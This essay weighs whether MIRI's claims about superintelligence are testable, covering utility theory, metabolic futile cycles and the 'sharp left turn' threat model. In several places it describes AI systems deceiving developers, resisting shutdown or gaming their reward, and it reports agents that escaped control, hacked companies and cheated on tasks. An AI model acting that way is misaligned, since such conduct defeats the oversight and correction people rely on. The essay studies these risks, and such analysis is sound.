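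In MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart attributed the change to growing pessimism about humanity solving the alignment problem "in time". He said MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes. It was also starting a team to work on technical questions of regulation.

The agent foundations team lasted until the middle of that year. Demski wrote in August that MIRI had eliminated it as part of the new strategy and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He asked readers to fund his research directly. That autumn he was looking for collaborators on the question of when an agent can trust its successor, which had been on MIRI's agenda since 2014. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on the same agenda at MIRI, took the other route that Soares and Yudkowsky had recommended and now works on genetic methods of raising human intelligence.

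MIRI's technical work in 2025 was mostly about governance. Its researchers studied what governments would need to halt dangerous AI development, and how countries could check that others had halted too. In November they published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. Yudkowsky and Soares also published their book for a general audience that year.

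### What a lack of time says about the theory

Most of MIRI's reasons for moving to policy bear on whether its research was still a good plan, not on whether its claims about superintelligence are true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 40% chance of producing a usable theory in thirty years and a 5% chance in ten. If it learns that it has ten years instead of thirty, its research is worth an eighth of what it was, but the group has learned nothing about whether a superintelligence would seek resources.

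Slow progress is different, because it is evidence about the subject. Altair hopes that people can reach a clean theory of agency by thinking. Suppose a small group has a 50% chance of major progress in ten years if such a theory is within reach, and a 10% chance otherwise. Someone who gave the theory even odds and then saw no major progress should lower its probability to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36%. The drop should be smaller in MIRI's case, since logical induction was a substantial result. Slow progress is also evidence only about whether a clean theory is within reach. An AI might be dangerous even if nobody ever finds a neat mathematical description of it.

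As MIRI's research stalled, its staff became more worried about extinction. That is reasonable if they have described the danger correctly, since they have less time left to solve the problem. But the work may also have stalled for ten years because they posed the problem badly. Soares came close to conceding this when he wrote that he couldn't yet name the problem precisely, and this explanation deserves some probability too.

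None of the many reasons MIRI gave for changing its plans was that an AI system had behaved differently from what agent foundations predicted. The capabilities of AlphaGo and GPT-4 surprised its researchers and affected their view of how much time was left. Soares published forecasts of MIRI's progress and recorded where he had been wrong, but the agent foundations agenda contained no comparable forecasts of what AI systems would do.

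## The 2021 demand for predictions from utility theory

On 14 September 2021, during the long written conversation in which Yudkowsky also discussed AlphaZero, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked him for the predictions that MIRI's agenda lacked. Yudkowsky had been arguing that any mind good enough at reaching goals will weigh outcomes and probabilities roughly as expected utility theory describes. Ngo asked how far the theory's successes in economics supported it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had shaped people to run around the savanna, yet they also went to the moon. Ngo replied that he wanted successful predictions.

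Yudkowsky said that utility theory made few new predictions, because people had usually already made the same ones for shallower reasons. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic who learns that this means orgasms will say that everyone already knew about them. But without the theory, he argued, there is no reason for organisms not to want to roll down hills instead. His own predictions from utility theory were just as obvious. People want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another.

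Ngo's premise was that deep, fundamental theories have a wide range of applications, including some that nobody had thought of. Evolution explains obvious facts, but biologists have also used it to predict new ones. It seemed very strange to him that expected utility theory could support such strong claims about things we can't check yet and tell us nothing about things we can. He also worried that people who find an elegant theory that fits the data they already have tend to overestimate how much the data favour it, and he thought that making predictions in advance was almost the only reliable protection.

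Yudkowsky did not know what "deep" meant for an idea this simple, and asked whether addition and probability were deep theories. Ngo said they were, and that both had led to novel predictions. For probability, he gave the example of the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, which seemed too easy to him. Ngo thought such cases were better than nothing.

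Yudkowsky distinguished two levels of confidence. With a detailed formal theory that had made correct advance predictions, he would be very confident. Otherwise he would say "it sure looks like X" and stay on the lookout for a miracle. He thought we had to take the second approach with AGI, because we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and have already seen what both did. Earlier that day he had put the chance that a miracle would save humanity below 10%, though he said this was largely because we seem unprepared to take advantage of one. So he was still quite confident about a theory he placed in the less certain group.

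### How to recognise a deep theory

Yudkowsky answered that people learn to recognise such theories by using them. He suggested practising a few dozen times on choices that supposedly violate expected utility, each time working out how to pump money from whoever makes them. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10p to swap any drink for one she prefers. Starting with tea, she pays for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, and ends up 30p poorer with the drink she started with. He thought people who had never worked with a simple idea that correctly extends to unobvious cases would mistake his reasoning for vague talk, like blaming capitalism for all the world's problems.

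Yudkowsky may well have this skill, but an outsider can't tell. In the comments under the published conversation, Ngo said he was asking what outside observers should believe if they don't have time to absorb Yudkowsky's intuitions. Other people have grand theories that link AGI to capitalism or to symbolic logic, and Ngo wanted a way to tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. For example, money flows and economies can be turbulent, but fluid dynamics isn't a theory of the economy.

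Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was treating probability theory as if it were Newton's theory of gravity, a claim about the world that gained support when it led astronomers to Neptune. He thought probability theory was more like calculus. It would have been odd to demand that Newton prove calculus was powerful, when the question was whether the planets moved as his equations said. On this view, Ngo should have asked how we know that a real AI will end up close to the ideal of expected utility. That is a better question, but Yudkowsky's comment did not answer it.

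### Wentworth's bacterium

John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher who sided with Yudkowsky, offered a prediction that can be tested on bacteria, without superintelligence or even a brain. A bacterium needs energy and various chemicals, called metabolites, and can often convert one into another and back. Wentworth predicted that at any time we can assign a value to each metabolite so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose products have less total value than its inputs. In an earlier post, *Embedded Agency*, he had argued that a bacterium's decisions should approximately maximise an expected utility that tracks its fitness in the environment where it evolved.

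Suppose there are two metabolites, A and B. One reaction uses a unit of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, to turn A into B. The other turns B back into A without recovering the ATP. Let the values be a, b and e, with e greater than zero. The first reaction is worthwhile only if b ≥ a + e, and the second only if a ≥ b. If both were worthwhile, a would be at least a + e, which is impossible. So the cell should never run both at once. Which one it switches off depends on what it has plenty of, as in this invented example:

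| Supply of B | Values of A, B and ATP | A + ATP → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 5, 8, 1 | 6 becomes 8: on | 8 becomes 5: off |
| Adequate | 5, 5.5, 1 | 6 becomes 5.5: off | 5.5 becomes 5: off |
| Plentiful | 5, 3, 1 | 6 becomes 3: off | 3 becomes 5: on |

A bacterium that ran both reactions would be in the same position as the woman with her tea. It would have the A and B it started with but less ATP. Biologists call this a futile cycle.

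Wentworth admitted that nobody needs utility theory to see that a cell shouldn't do this. The theory adds more when there are many reactions. Suppose the cell turns A into B using one ATP, B into C, and C back into A. Each step could be part of a sensible pathway, yet no set of positive values fits all three. In general, positive values for everything exist exactly when no combination of the active reactions leaves the cell with less of something without more of anything else. Wentworth likewise said that, to someone who understands the theory, the prediction is just that organisms don't waste resources.

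He also used expected utility to sketch a prediction about uncertainty. The value of a stored resource, such as fat, should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism might soon face, with the same weights for every store. A cell's choices are incoherent if it builds up its energy store as though famine had a 20% chance and its nitrogen store as though the same famine had a 60% chance. This would be a more distinctive test than looking for futile cycles, but a harder one, because biologists would first have to work out what each store is worth in each environment.

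Wentworth expected occasional exceptions. If a cell seems to waste resources, he predicted, biologists who investigate will most likely find that it is doing something useful they hadn't understood. If they find nothing of the kind, he wrote, that is "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

### Wasteful cycles in real cells

Wentworth said he had seen no empirical results on these predictions, but biologists had already worked out much the same rule. In *Enzyme economy in metabolic networks*, Liebermeister (2014) assumed that a cell sets the levels of its enzymes, the proteins that drive its reactions, to maximise metabolic benefit minus enzyme cost. At the best level, slightly more of an enzyme would add as much cost as benefit. Since every enzyme has a cost, every active enzyme must also bring a benefit. It follows that each metabolite has an "economic potential", that reactions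 must lead from lower to higher potential, and that an optimal cell has no futile cycles. The cell does not need to measure these values. According to *Metabolic fluxes and value production* (2014), it cannot sense them directly, though metabolite levels could act as signals for them.

Biologists also use a related idea in flux balance analysis, a standard way to predict reaction rates. They calculate the rates that would maximise some goal, often growth, and the calculation also gives each metabolite a "shadow price", roughly how much more the cell could grow with a little more of that metabolite. *Flux Imbalance Analysis and the Sensitivity of Cellular Growth* concentrates on these prices. So Yudkowsky was right that other people tend to reach the theory's predictions first. Wentworth's example still partly answers Ngo, because an outsider applied the theory far from economics and arrived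 at a rule that specialists had derived independently, which shows that the idea is precise enough to use. It doesn't show that cells obey the rule, because Liebermeister also started by assuming that they optimise.

The evidence from real cells is mixed. In the bacterium *E. coli*, one enzyme uses ATP to turn fructose-6-phosphate into fructose-1,6-bisphosphate, and another reverses this without recovering the ATP, as in the example with A and B. According to *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics*, cells usually regulate this cycle tightly and keep it to a minimum. But the same paper cites measurements of a different cycle, which used 8.2% of the ATP that *E. coli* produced when growing so slowly that it took about 69 hours to double. The waste increased as growth slowed, even though saving energy matters most when food is scarce.

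*Controlled burn* (Jakowec and Finkel, 2025) reviews many more such cases. *Streptococcus cremoris* runs the fructose cycle when it is short of food. Some nitrogen-fixing bacteria leak ammonia and then spend energy to take it back in. If only metabolites have value, no set of values fits these cells' behavior, so Wentworth's first prediction fails for them and his fallback prediction is the one left to test.

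Biologists have proposed uses for the waste. A cycle can make a cell more responsive. If a reaction runs at 100 units a second forwards and 90 backwards, a 10% increase in the forward rate doubles the net flow from 10 to 20. A cycle may also prepare the cell for a change of food. In *Glycolysis/gluconeogenesis specialization in microbes is driven by biochemical constraints of flux sensing*, *E. coli* hardly grew for about five hours after a switch from glucose to acetate. Jakowec and Finkel cite simulations in which cells that kept more of the enzymes for both directions wasted more energy but recovered sooner. The heat from a cycle might also help to fight viruses.

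Wentworth's fallback prediction has therefore done fairly well, but many of these functions are only suggestions, and it is easy to suggest a function for almost anything. A stricter test is to remove the cycle and see whether the cell does worse. Jakowec and Finkel's own laboratory studied a cycle in which starving *E. coli* make the sugar trehalose, break it down and make it again. They think the cycle helps the cell monitor its carbon supply. But mutants that could not break down trehalose had more ATP and outcompeted normal cells in the same culture. This is what we would expect if the cycle were waste, at least in a laboratory flask.

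A defender can say that *E. coli* did not evolve in a flask. *Constraint-Based Model of Shewanella oneidensis MR-1 Metabolism* similarly suggests that another bacterium may waste energy in oxygen-rich conditions because it is not adapted to them. The defender's reply resembles the deferral reply because it puts the real test somewhere else. But biologists can imitate natural conditions and run the test, and they can list the possible violations beforehand. The *Shewanella* paper used a computer to find the 130 smallest energy-wasting cycles in its model of the bacterium, each with between 2 and 11 reactions.

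Even when a cell avoids waste as predicted, the usual explanation may be wrong. Biologists had long supposed that bacteria making sugar switch off the enzyme pyruvate kinase to avoid a futile cycle. *Allosteric regulation of pyruvate kinase enables efficient and robust gluconeogenesis* tested this in *Bacillus subtilis*. Mutants that failed to switch the enzyme off did badly when they had to live on malate. Deleting another enzyme broke the cycle but rescued none of the defects, so something other than the cycle's wasted energy was harming the mutants.

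Wentworth expected many more exceptions in cells' signalling networks, because his simple version of the theory leaves out the value of information. Researchers at AMOLF, a Dutch physics institute, found that *E. coli* collects the information that is most valuable for the resources it takes to collect, rather than the information that would best predict its future, according to AMOLF's *Research highlights*. Utility theory can easily accommodate that result once it includes the resources needed to collect information. The result would be better support for the theory if someone had used the theory to predict it.

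### Carnot's engine and the unseen source

Adam Shimi, who was studying the methods of alignment research, read Wentworth's first comment as saying that the theory would survive even if the prediction failed. He asked which parts of the theory could turn out to be wrong. Wentworth answered that the fallback was itself a falsifiable prediction. Theories often fail because some side assumption doesn't hold, he said, and then we expect to be able to find the violation. Shimi called this a great way of framing it.

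It is a good answer, and Bohr gave a similar one when he traced Fowler's awkward spectral lines to helium. But Wentworth did not say how long biologists should look, and until he does, anyone can claim that a cycle with no known function has an undiscovered one. Counting the results would help, because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular cycle has no use. If biologists tested fifty futile cycles in realistic conditions and found a benefit in forty-five, the theory would look strong, and if they found a benefit in only five, it would look weak.

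Another commenter, Vaniver, compared utility theory with thermodynamics. No heat engine can be more efficient than Sadi Carnot's ideal engine, whose efficiency is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin, for example, can turn at most 40% of the heat it takes in into work. If someone showed Vaniver an engine that seemed to beat the limit, he would conclude that it was drawing on some unseen source of energy. He could change his mind if he saw enough such engines, or a rival theory that explained both them and the old observations.

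The comparison favours thermodynamics, because physicists have an exact limit and can measure the heat going in and the work coming out. If the limit is 40%, an engine that takes in 100 joules of heat and does 50 joules of work has to get at least 10 from somewhere else, so they know how much to look for. Wentworth's theory does not predict how large the hidden benefit of a futile cycle should be unless biologists first estimate what the wasted ATP is worth to the cell. One reader also pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines, so fuel cells, for example, are exempt. But engineers can tell whether a device is a heat engine without checking whether it obeys Carnot's limit, and agent foundations needs an equally clear way to tell which systems it applies to.

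A commenter called dxu went further and argued that some theories are so close to logical necessity that a lack of novel predictions hardly matters. Conservation of energy, for example, follows by Emmy Noether's theorem from the fact that the laws of physics do not change over time. Someone who understands the proof can no longer imagine our laws without conservation of energy. A critic would have to find a flaw in the proof or show that the laws do change over time. In the same way, dxu thought, a critic of utility theory should say where it fails for AI instead of taking the shortcut of asking for predictions.

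Ngo objected that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the same rule would require us to accept every grand theory of AGI until we had refuted it. Shimi made a more useful distinction: he could easily imagine problems that addition doesn't fit, even though he did not imagine a world in which addition was false. Vaniver agreed that it was reasonable to ask how we could tell whether a theory is relevant to a subject. That question is still open for theorems about utility and AI, and critics also dispute what the theorems establish.

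### What a bacterium can show about AI

Ngo called Wentworth's example very useful and wanted more like it. The example shows that researchers can test part of the theory on existing organisms, so not all tests must wait for superintelligence. Yudkowsky had committed to this during the conversation, saying that the theory's claims about what we can check now are of the same kind as its claims about what we can't check yet.

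Even perfectly thrifty bacteria would be very weak evidence about AI. Natural selection has been removing waste from bacteria for billions of years, while companies train AI models for months, on very different tasks. Bacteria would probably be equally thrifty whether or not a superintelligence would be dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Likewise, a wasteful bacterium would not show that superintelligence is safe, though it would count against the claim that strong selection reliably produces coherent behaviour.

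Wentworth also distinguished coherence from consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their outcomes. He thought that consequentialism tends to produce coherence, but that either can occur without the other. For example, a system with plenty of resources can reach its goal wastefully, and a bacterium can balance its metabolism without foreseeing anything. The warnings about superintelligence depend mainly on consequentialism, since resisting shutdown takes foresight.

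One reader wondered whether Ngo would accept the successes of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward and comes close to applying expected utility directly. Ngo said he would have to think much more about it. Applying Wentworth's method to AI agents that spend money and computing time on their tasks would be a more direct test. Researchers could record what an agent gives up and what it gets, and look for loops in which it uses money or computing time and ends up where it started.

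## The sharp left turn

Biologists can look for Wentworth's futile cycles in any living cell, but Nate Soares's best-known warning is harder to check because it concerns something no AI has yet done. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some team's AI would eventually start to apply its abilities far outside its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. At the same time, the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would fail. He called this the sharp left turn, and anyone who expects it has a reason to discount the good behaviour of every earlier model.

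### Why abilities should outrun goals

An AI that schedules trains and an AI that designs proteins both do better if they form accurate beliefs, notice their mistakes and work out what their actions will lead to. Soares therefore thinks that training on many tasks teaches the same general skill repeatedly, much as sharing out apples and counting money both teach arithmetic. He calls this skill an attractor well because systems that start out different tend to develop it. A system with enough of this skill can do things nobody trained it to do, as humans did when they went to the moon.

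Nothing comparable pulls an AI towards the goals its developers want. Yudkowsky explained why in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's website. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal may still do the right thing in every training case, which leaves training nothing to correct. Suppose a company rewards an AI medical assistant whenever patients report that they feel better. An assistant that wants healthy patients and one that wants favourable reports will behave alike as long as treating people is the easiest way to get such reports.

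Soares also expects the general skill to undo some of the good behaviour. Developers may train an AI to let them switch it off, but instrumental convergence will give it a reason to resist. Yudkowsky compared this training to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system might learn the exception for the sums it practised, but he would expect the exception to break down on new ones.

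The claim about beliefs is the strongest part of this argument. The claim about goals depends more on how the AI is trained, because people can correct a wrong goal in any training case they think to include, even if contact with reality wouldn't correct it. The point about shutdown depends on the disputed premise of instrumental convergence, that the AI plans towards a goal of its own.

According to *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of Soares's post, many readers in the field missed that he was describing a specific process by which a model's good behaviour breaks down as its abilities generalise. So a model that becomes more able and behaves a little worse is not necessarily an example of the turn.

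### Human evolution and the OpenMind story

Soares's main evidence is the one known case in which an optimising process produced general intelligence. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including through its relatives. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment this kept their behaviour close to what selection favoured. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

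Yudkowsky adds that the break came late. He estimates that people took up farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and even farming did not immediately cause the break. Contraception and many other things then arrived in a burst. Anyone watching the first 40,000 years would have seen little to worry about.

To show how this could mislead an AI company, Soares invented one called OpenMind. Its engineers train AI systems in video games and simulations, and find it easy to make them pursue an objective described in English. They train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. The training works, and the engineers conclude that they have been lucky and alignment is easy. Then one system takes the turn, after which it aims to avoid shutdown and will deceive the engineers if that helps.

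Soares and an optimist would both expect OpenMind's good results, so those results don't show which of them is right. But the story also contains a more specific prediction. The engineers had trained the system not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that training still works after the turn, while the training about shutdown does not. If Yudkowsky's reason for the difference is right, weaker systems might show a milder version of it. Researchers could test this by correcting some of a present model's false beliefs and some of its unwanted aims, putting it in unfamiliar situations, and seeing which corrections hold better. A defender could reply that the difference only appears at the turn, but Yudkowsky's reason applies to training at any level of capability.

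### What safe systems can show

Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that researchers can gather "all sorts of information" from systems too weak to kill anyone, but he claims that this information will leave out some of the problems that matter most.

Some problems appear only when an AI has an option that weaker AIs lack. For example, an AI can't seriously consider replacing its programmers until it could expect to succeed. Researchers can imitate that situation in a toy setting and train the AI against the bad choice, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce patches that a superintelligence would break. Other problems may go away after a first patch and return when the AI is more capable. If abilities rise quickly, many problems may appear at about the same time.

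He also roughly guessed how many problems will come late. One of them is that an AI deliberately changes its behaviour to look better to its programmers. If we assume, knowing nothing else, that this problem appears at a typical time, then about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after that one.

We can try to check that guess against recent models. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, looked back on the first models that companies had trained heavily by reward. He wrote that OpenAI's o1 had shown high rates of deception in evaluations and that its successor, o3, lied a lot. If this is an early form of what Yudkowsky had in mind, then by his guess about half of the problems should have appeared by now, and researchers have plenty to study without a superintelligence. If it is something else, for example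 because o1 was not trying to look trustworthy to its developers, we have not yet reached the point where his guess starts to apply.

Yudkowsky allowed for one way round the difficulty, which is that researchers who foresee a problem can try to produce it early in the laboratory and study it there. This helps only if they foresee all the dangerous problems, produce all of them, and find solutions that still work later, which he said "sounds possibly kinda hard". He is right that no such programme could prove a superintelligence safe, but if researchers seriously tried to produce a problem and failed, that would be some evidence that the problem arises less naturally than he thinks.

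### Naming evidence in advance

In a footnote, Soares imagined a reader asking whether his view was unfalsifiable, since he seemed ready to keep believing that alignment was hard while evidence accumulated that it was easy. He answered that he did not intend to ignore evidence. He was naming in advance some things he would not count as such evidence, partly so that he could refer back to the post when people later "crow" and ask him to change his mind.

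His example was skill at moral questions. He had heard that language models could learn to answer these as well as any other questions, and he expected models to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, which would create a false sense of security. He compared this to chimps learning from human cues more easily than squirrels do, which doesn't make a chimp with enhanced intelligence any more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes.

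ChatGPT came out later the same year, so nobody can say he made this exclusion to explain away polite chatbots. He also wrote that moral skill is not much evidence "either way", so he could not cite a new model's bad moral answers as support for his view.

Soares's expectation about alignment measures has held up so far. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Optimists expected this improvement too, so it doesn't favor his view over theirs. It does favor his view over that of any pessimist who expected more capable models to behave steadily worse, a possibility that MIRI's machine-learning agenda had raised in 2016.

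He would set aside the evidence discussed so far. He said that a better technical understanding of intelligence would change his mind, as would a full superintelligence that had never taken the turn, though he admitted that the latter would come too late to be useful. He could also imagine some thresholds of ability that "might" persuade him if AI passed them without a turn. He did not say what they were, but hoped he would know them when he saw them.

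He conceded that we already have most of the warning evidence he expects us to get, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. "I assure you that I do not consider this property to be convenient," he wrote. He seems sincere, but his position still leaves an outsider with no observation to wait for.

### What the missing threshold costs

Suppose someone thinks the turn has an 80% chance of happening and is equally likely to come at each of ten steps of ability. Each step then has a probability of 8%, and the remaining 20% is the probability of no turn. After six steps without a turn, the four steps left initially had a combined probability of 32%, so the probability of a turn is now 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.20) ≈ 61.5%. After nine steps without a turn, it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20) ≈ 28.6%. The last column of the table shows the probabilities for someone who spreads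 the same 80% over a hundred steps.

| Steps passed without a turn | Probability of a turn, ten steps | Probability that the next step brings it, ten steps | Probability of a turn, a hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| 3 | 73.7% | 10.5% | 79.5% |
| 6 | 61.5% | 15.4% | 79.0% |
| 9 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 78.4% |
| 10 | 0% | none left | 78.3% |

With ten steps, each step that passes without a turn lowers the probability that one will ever come but raises the probability that it will come at the next step. Someone can therefore correctly become less sure of the theory and more nervous about the next model.

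The person with a hundred steps hardly has to change her mind. But she must accept that the next step has less than a 1% chance of bringing the turn, which makes it hard for her to claim that the turn is near.

A defender may think the early steps are nearly safe, as Yudkowsky's remark about farming suggests. She could put 2% on each of the first six steps and 17% on each of the last four. Six quiet steps would lower her probability only from 80% to about 77%. This is legitimate if she states these probabilities beforehand.

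If nobody states a range, nothing lowers the 80%, because whenever a model is developed without a turn, a defender can say that the turn was always going to come later. That implies this step had no chance of bringing it. Unless she knew that beforehand, and so could have told everyone the step was safe, her probability should fall.

Soares presumably gave no range because he does not know where the threshold is, but people ordinarily express that kind of uncertainty with a wide probability distribution. Physicists did not know the mass of the Higgs boson, yet they could still say by what energy something had to appear.

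### Dividing the prediction into parts

In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, four DeepMind researchers (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the prediction easier to check by separating it into three claims. The first is that an AI's abilities will generalise to many areas in which nobody trained it. The second is that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this transition. The third is that people will be unable to prevent the harm, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't find a solution fast enough. Krakovna and colleagues treated suddenness as an optional feature that raises the risk.

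If the theory doesn't require a sudden turn, gradual progress doesn't refute it. Gradual progress does make the claim about people less likely, since they would have longer to react. Companies partly test the claim about techniques whenever they change how they build models. Leike describes one such change, a large increase in reinforcement learning. Some theories of misalignment had implied that this would produce deceptive models with goals of their own, and he says it had not been obvious that models would stay aligned. The early results worried him, but he now thinks that alignment, though unsolved, looks increasingly solvable. That should count modestly against the claim that old techniques fail at each large change, although a defender of the theory can reply that this change wasn't the sharp left turn.

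Krakovna and colleagues also asked how an AI might learn faster than its training teaches it. It might write documents for itself, or build up a memory until its knowledge passes some critical point. In a follow-up post, Soares said he expected many of an AI's gains to come from outside training, in the way that much of what people can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. He was answering an objection, which he attributed to Vivek Hebbar, that if every correction in training makes an AI slightly more able and slightly better behaved, enough training should make it both able and well behaved. Soares thought this assumed that all the gains come from training. He also expected the present close link between a model's abilities and its alignment, which Evan Hubinger had pointed out to him, to end after the turn.

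The growth in an AI's abilities after its developers stop training it would make a usable marker, because outsiders can check it without deciding whether the AI has misbehaved. Soares did not offer this as one of his thresholds, but it fits his account better than a list of test scores would.

### Whether evolution is evidence

Soares sets aside most evidence from present models, so his confidence depends heavily on human evolution. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution provides no evidence about AI on this point, because the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks.

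Most of what an animal learns dies with it, while its genes carry over. Pope assumed, conservatively, that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. When humans began to pass on what they learned, even one part in 10,000 surviving each generation would have let culture advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. The leap was so large because nearly all of the learning had previously been lost. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one large training run, so Pope saw no comparable source of sudden gains for an AI. He compared evolution to a car company that fitted landmines as hubcaps. Its cars exploded, but that is no evidence that other companies' cars will.

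Pope also had an answer about goals. He argued that each brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so people today are not ancestral humans moved to a new environment. On this view, contraception is not a case of a trained system changing its behaviour once deployed.

Pope accepted that AI might still advance very quickly, for instance if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data, but he expected those processes to be less abrupt and easier to experiment on. As a test, he listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in ability, and predicted that no advance would badly damage any technique. Readers can check each of the 88 pairs. Pope at least said what he expected to see in systems that already existed, although, as defenders of the sharp left turn will point out, none of the eleven advances was the turn.

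Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thought Soares had a point. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks open-ended progress needs people or machines to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. Pope had observed that language models take in ideas as readily as humans do, but Byrnes thought this dealt only with generating ideas. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense and build on them. AlphaZero could improve on its own only because the rules of chess determined who had won. The language models of early 2025, Byrnes wrote, could not yet select ideas in a way that accumulated. A model that spots a mistake in one conversation has usually lost the correction by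 the next, whereas a person who sees that a belief is wrong can drop it for good.

Byrnes replaced evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs human brains 100,000 years ago. She gives people drives such as hunger and pain so that they will pass on their genes, tests them in Africa, and then leaves them alone until 2025. She returns to find ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and people who take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that such a designer should be fairly pleased, because most people still want children and humanity has not died out. Byrnes answered that we can't know what Ev would have wanted, because many different goals could have led her to the same design. His point was that she would be surprised, and that developers may be surprised by their AIs in the same way.

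The obvious weakness of the story is that Ev went away, whereas developers can watch their systems and correct them. Byrnes called this a big deal. He also took seriously the opposite claim, that good motives generalise further than abilities. People often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Byrnes can't make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes anyone making one, and an AI that had learned his preferences could apply them to technology he doesn't understand. He doubts that this is enough once an AI keeps changing its own ideas and options without human involvement, and he leaned pessimistic in the end, "although who knows".

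Ev repairs the analogy, but an invented designer can only illustrate how a surprise might happen. She isn't evidence that it will. If Pope is right about the cause of the human leap, the one real case supports Soares much less than he supposed, and his argument has to rest mainly on the reasoning about wrong beliefs and wrong goals. That reasoning can justify concern, but it would take more to justify 80%.

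### Whether anyone thinks it has happened

In the comments on his review, Byrnes wrote that the turn "has not happened yet", so arguments about how an AI would behave after it were untested, and nobody could settle them by looking at the language models of the day. A reader had argued that if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, techniques that work on one should work on the next. Byrnes replied that he meant a different kind of improvement, like that of humans, who have had much the same brains for 100,000 years and went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help. Language models, by contrast, get better because people give them more data, more computing power and better training.

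This is the deferral reply with a condition, which outsiders can check, for when it applies. Someone could give a group of AI agents a month to work on a subject in which no program can mark their answers, with no new training data, and see whether they know more at the end. Byrnes would not count AI systems that help to build better AI, because he compares them to early humans breeding cleverer children. So the signs mentioned in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that AI has begun to speed up its own development would not by themselves meet his condition.

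Other statements also put the dangerous stage in the future. MIRI's *The Problem*, reposted on LessWrong in August 2025, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. That range of dates is some help, but it doesn't specify which abilities should bring the turn. Even the optimistic essay *Alignment will happen by default* says the biggest objection to its view is that AIs are not yet clever enough to take over.

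By September 2026 the worried side had more alarming material. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July. Borrowing a description from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they wrote that one secret AI "civilization" after another formed over the summer, with swarms of agents working together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access.

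Those events support instrumental convergence. They also count against the expectation that such problems will stay hidden until it is too late, since people found the agents and were able to report on them. The events were not the sharp left turn as Soares described it in 2022, because no agent came close to threatening the world single-handedly. But agents that argue, choose leaders and pass on messages are closer to having a culture than the models Pope wrote about in 2023. Each group ended and the next started from scratch, much like the animals in Pope's account, whose learning dies with them. If a company let such a group keep its records, and the group kept improving without further training, that would be the transition Byrnes describes, and observers could see whether the agents' good behaviour lasted through it.

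## Language models and the old predictions about human values

Soares said in 2022 that a language model's skill at moral questions would tell him little. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which gave sensible answers to most ordinary moral questions and usually did what its users meant. That October, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's writers had originally expected difficulty both in giving a machine a correct description of what people value and in making the machine care about it. He thought GPT-4 had shown that providing the description was easier than they had said.

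Barnett's claim was about what MIRI called value identification, which means finding a function that assigns the right value to any outcome, so that engineers could give it to an AI as a goal. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to doing this as well as an average person, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a reasonable answer. He complained afterwards that his claim had been misread. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His point was that people could get usable judgments about value from a model, which takes more than the model understanding human values but does not require it to care about them.

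### What the older texts predicted

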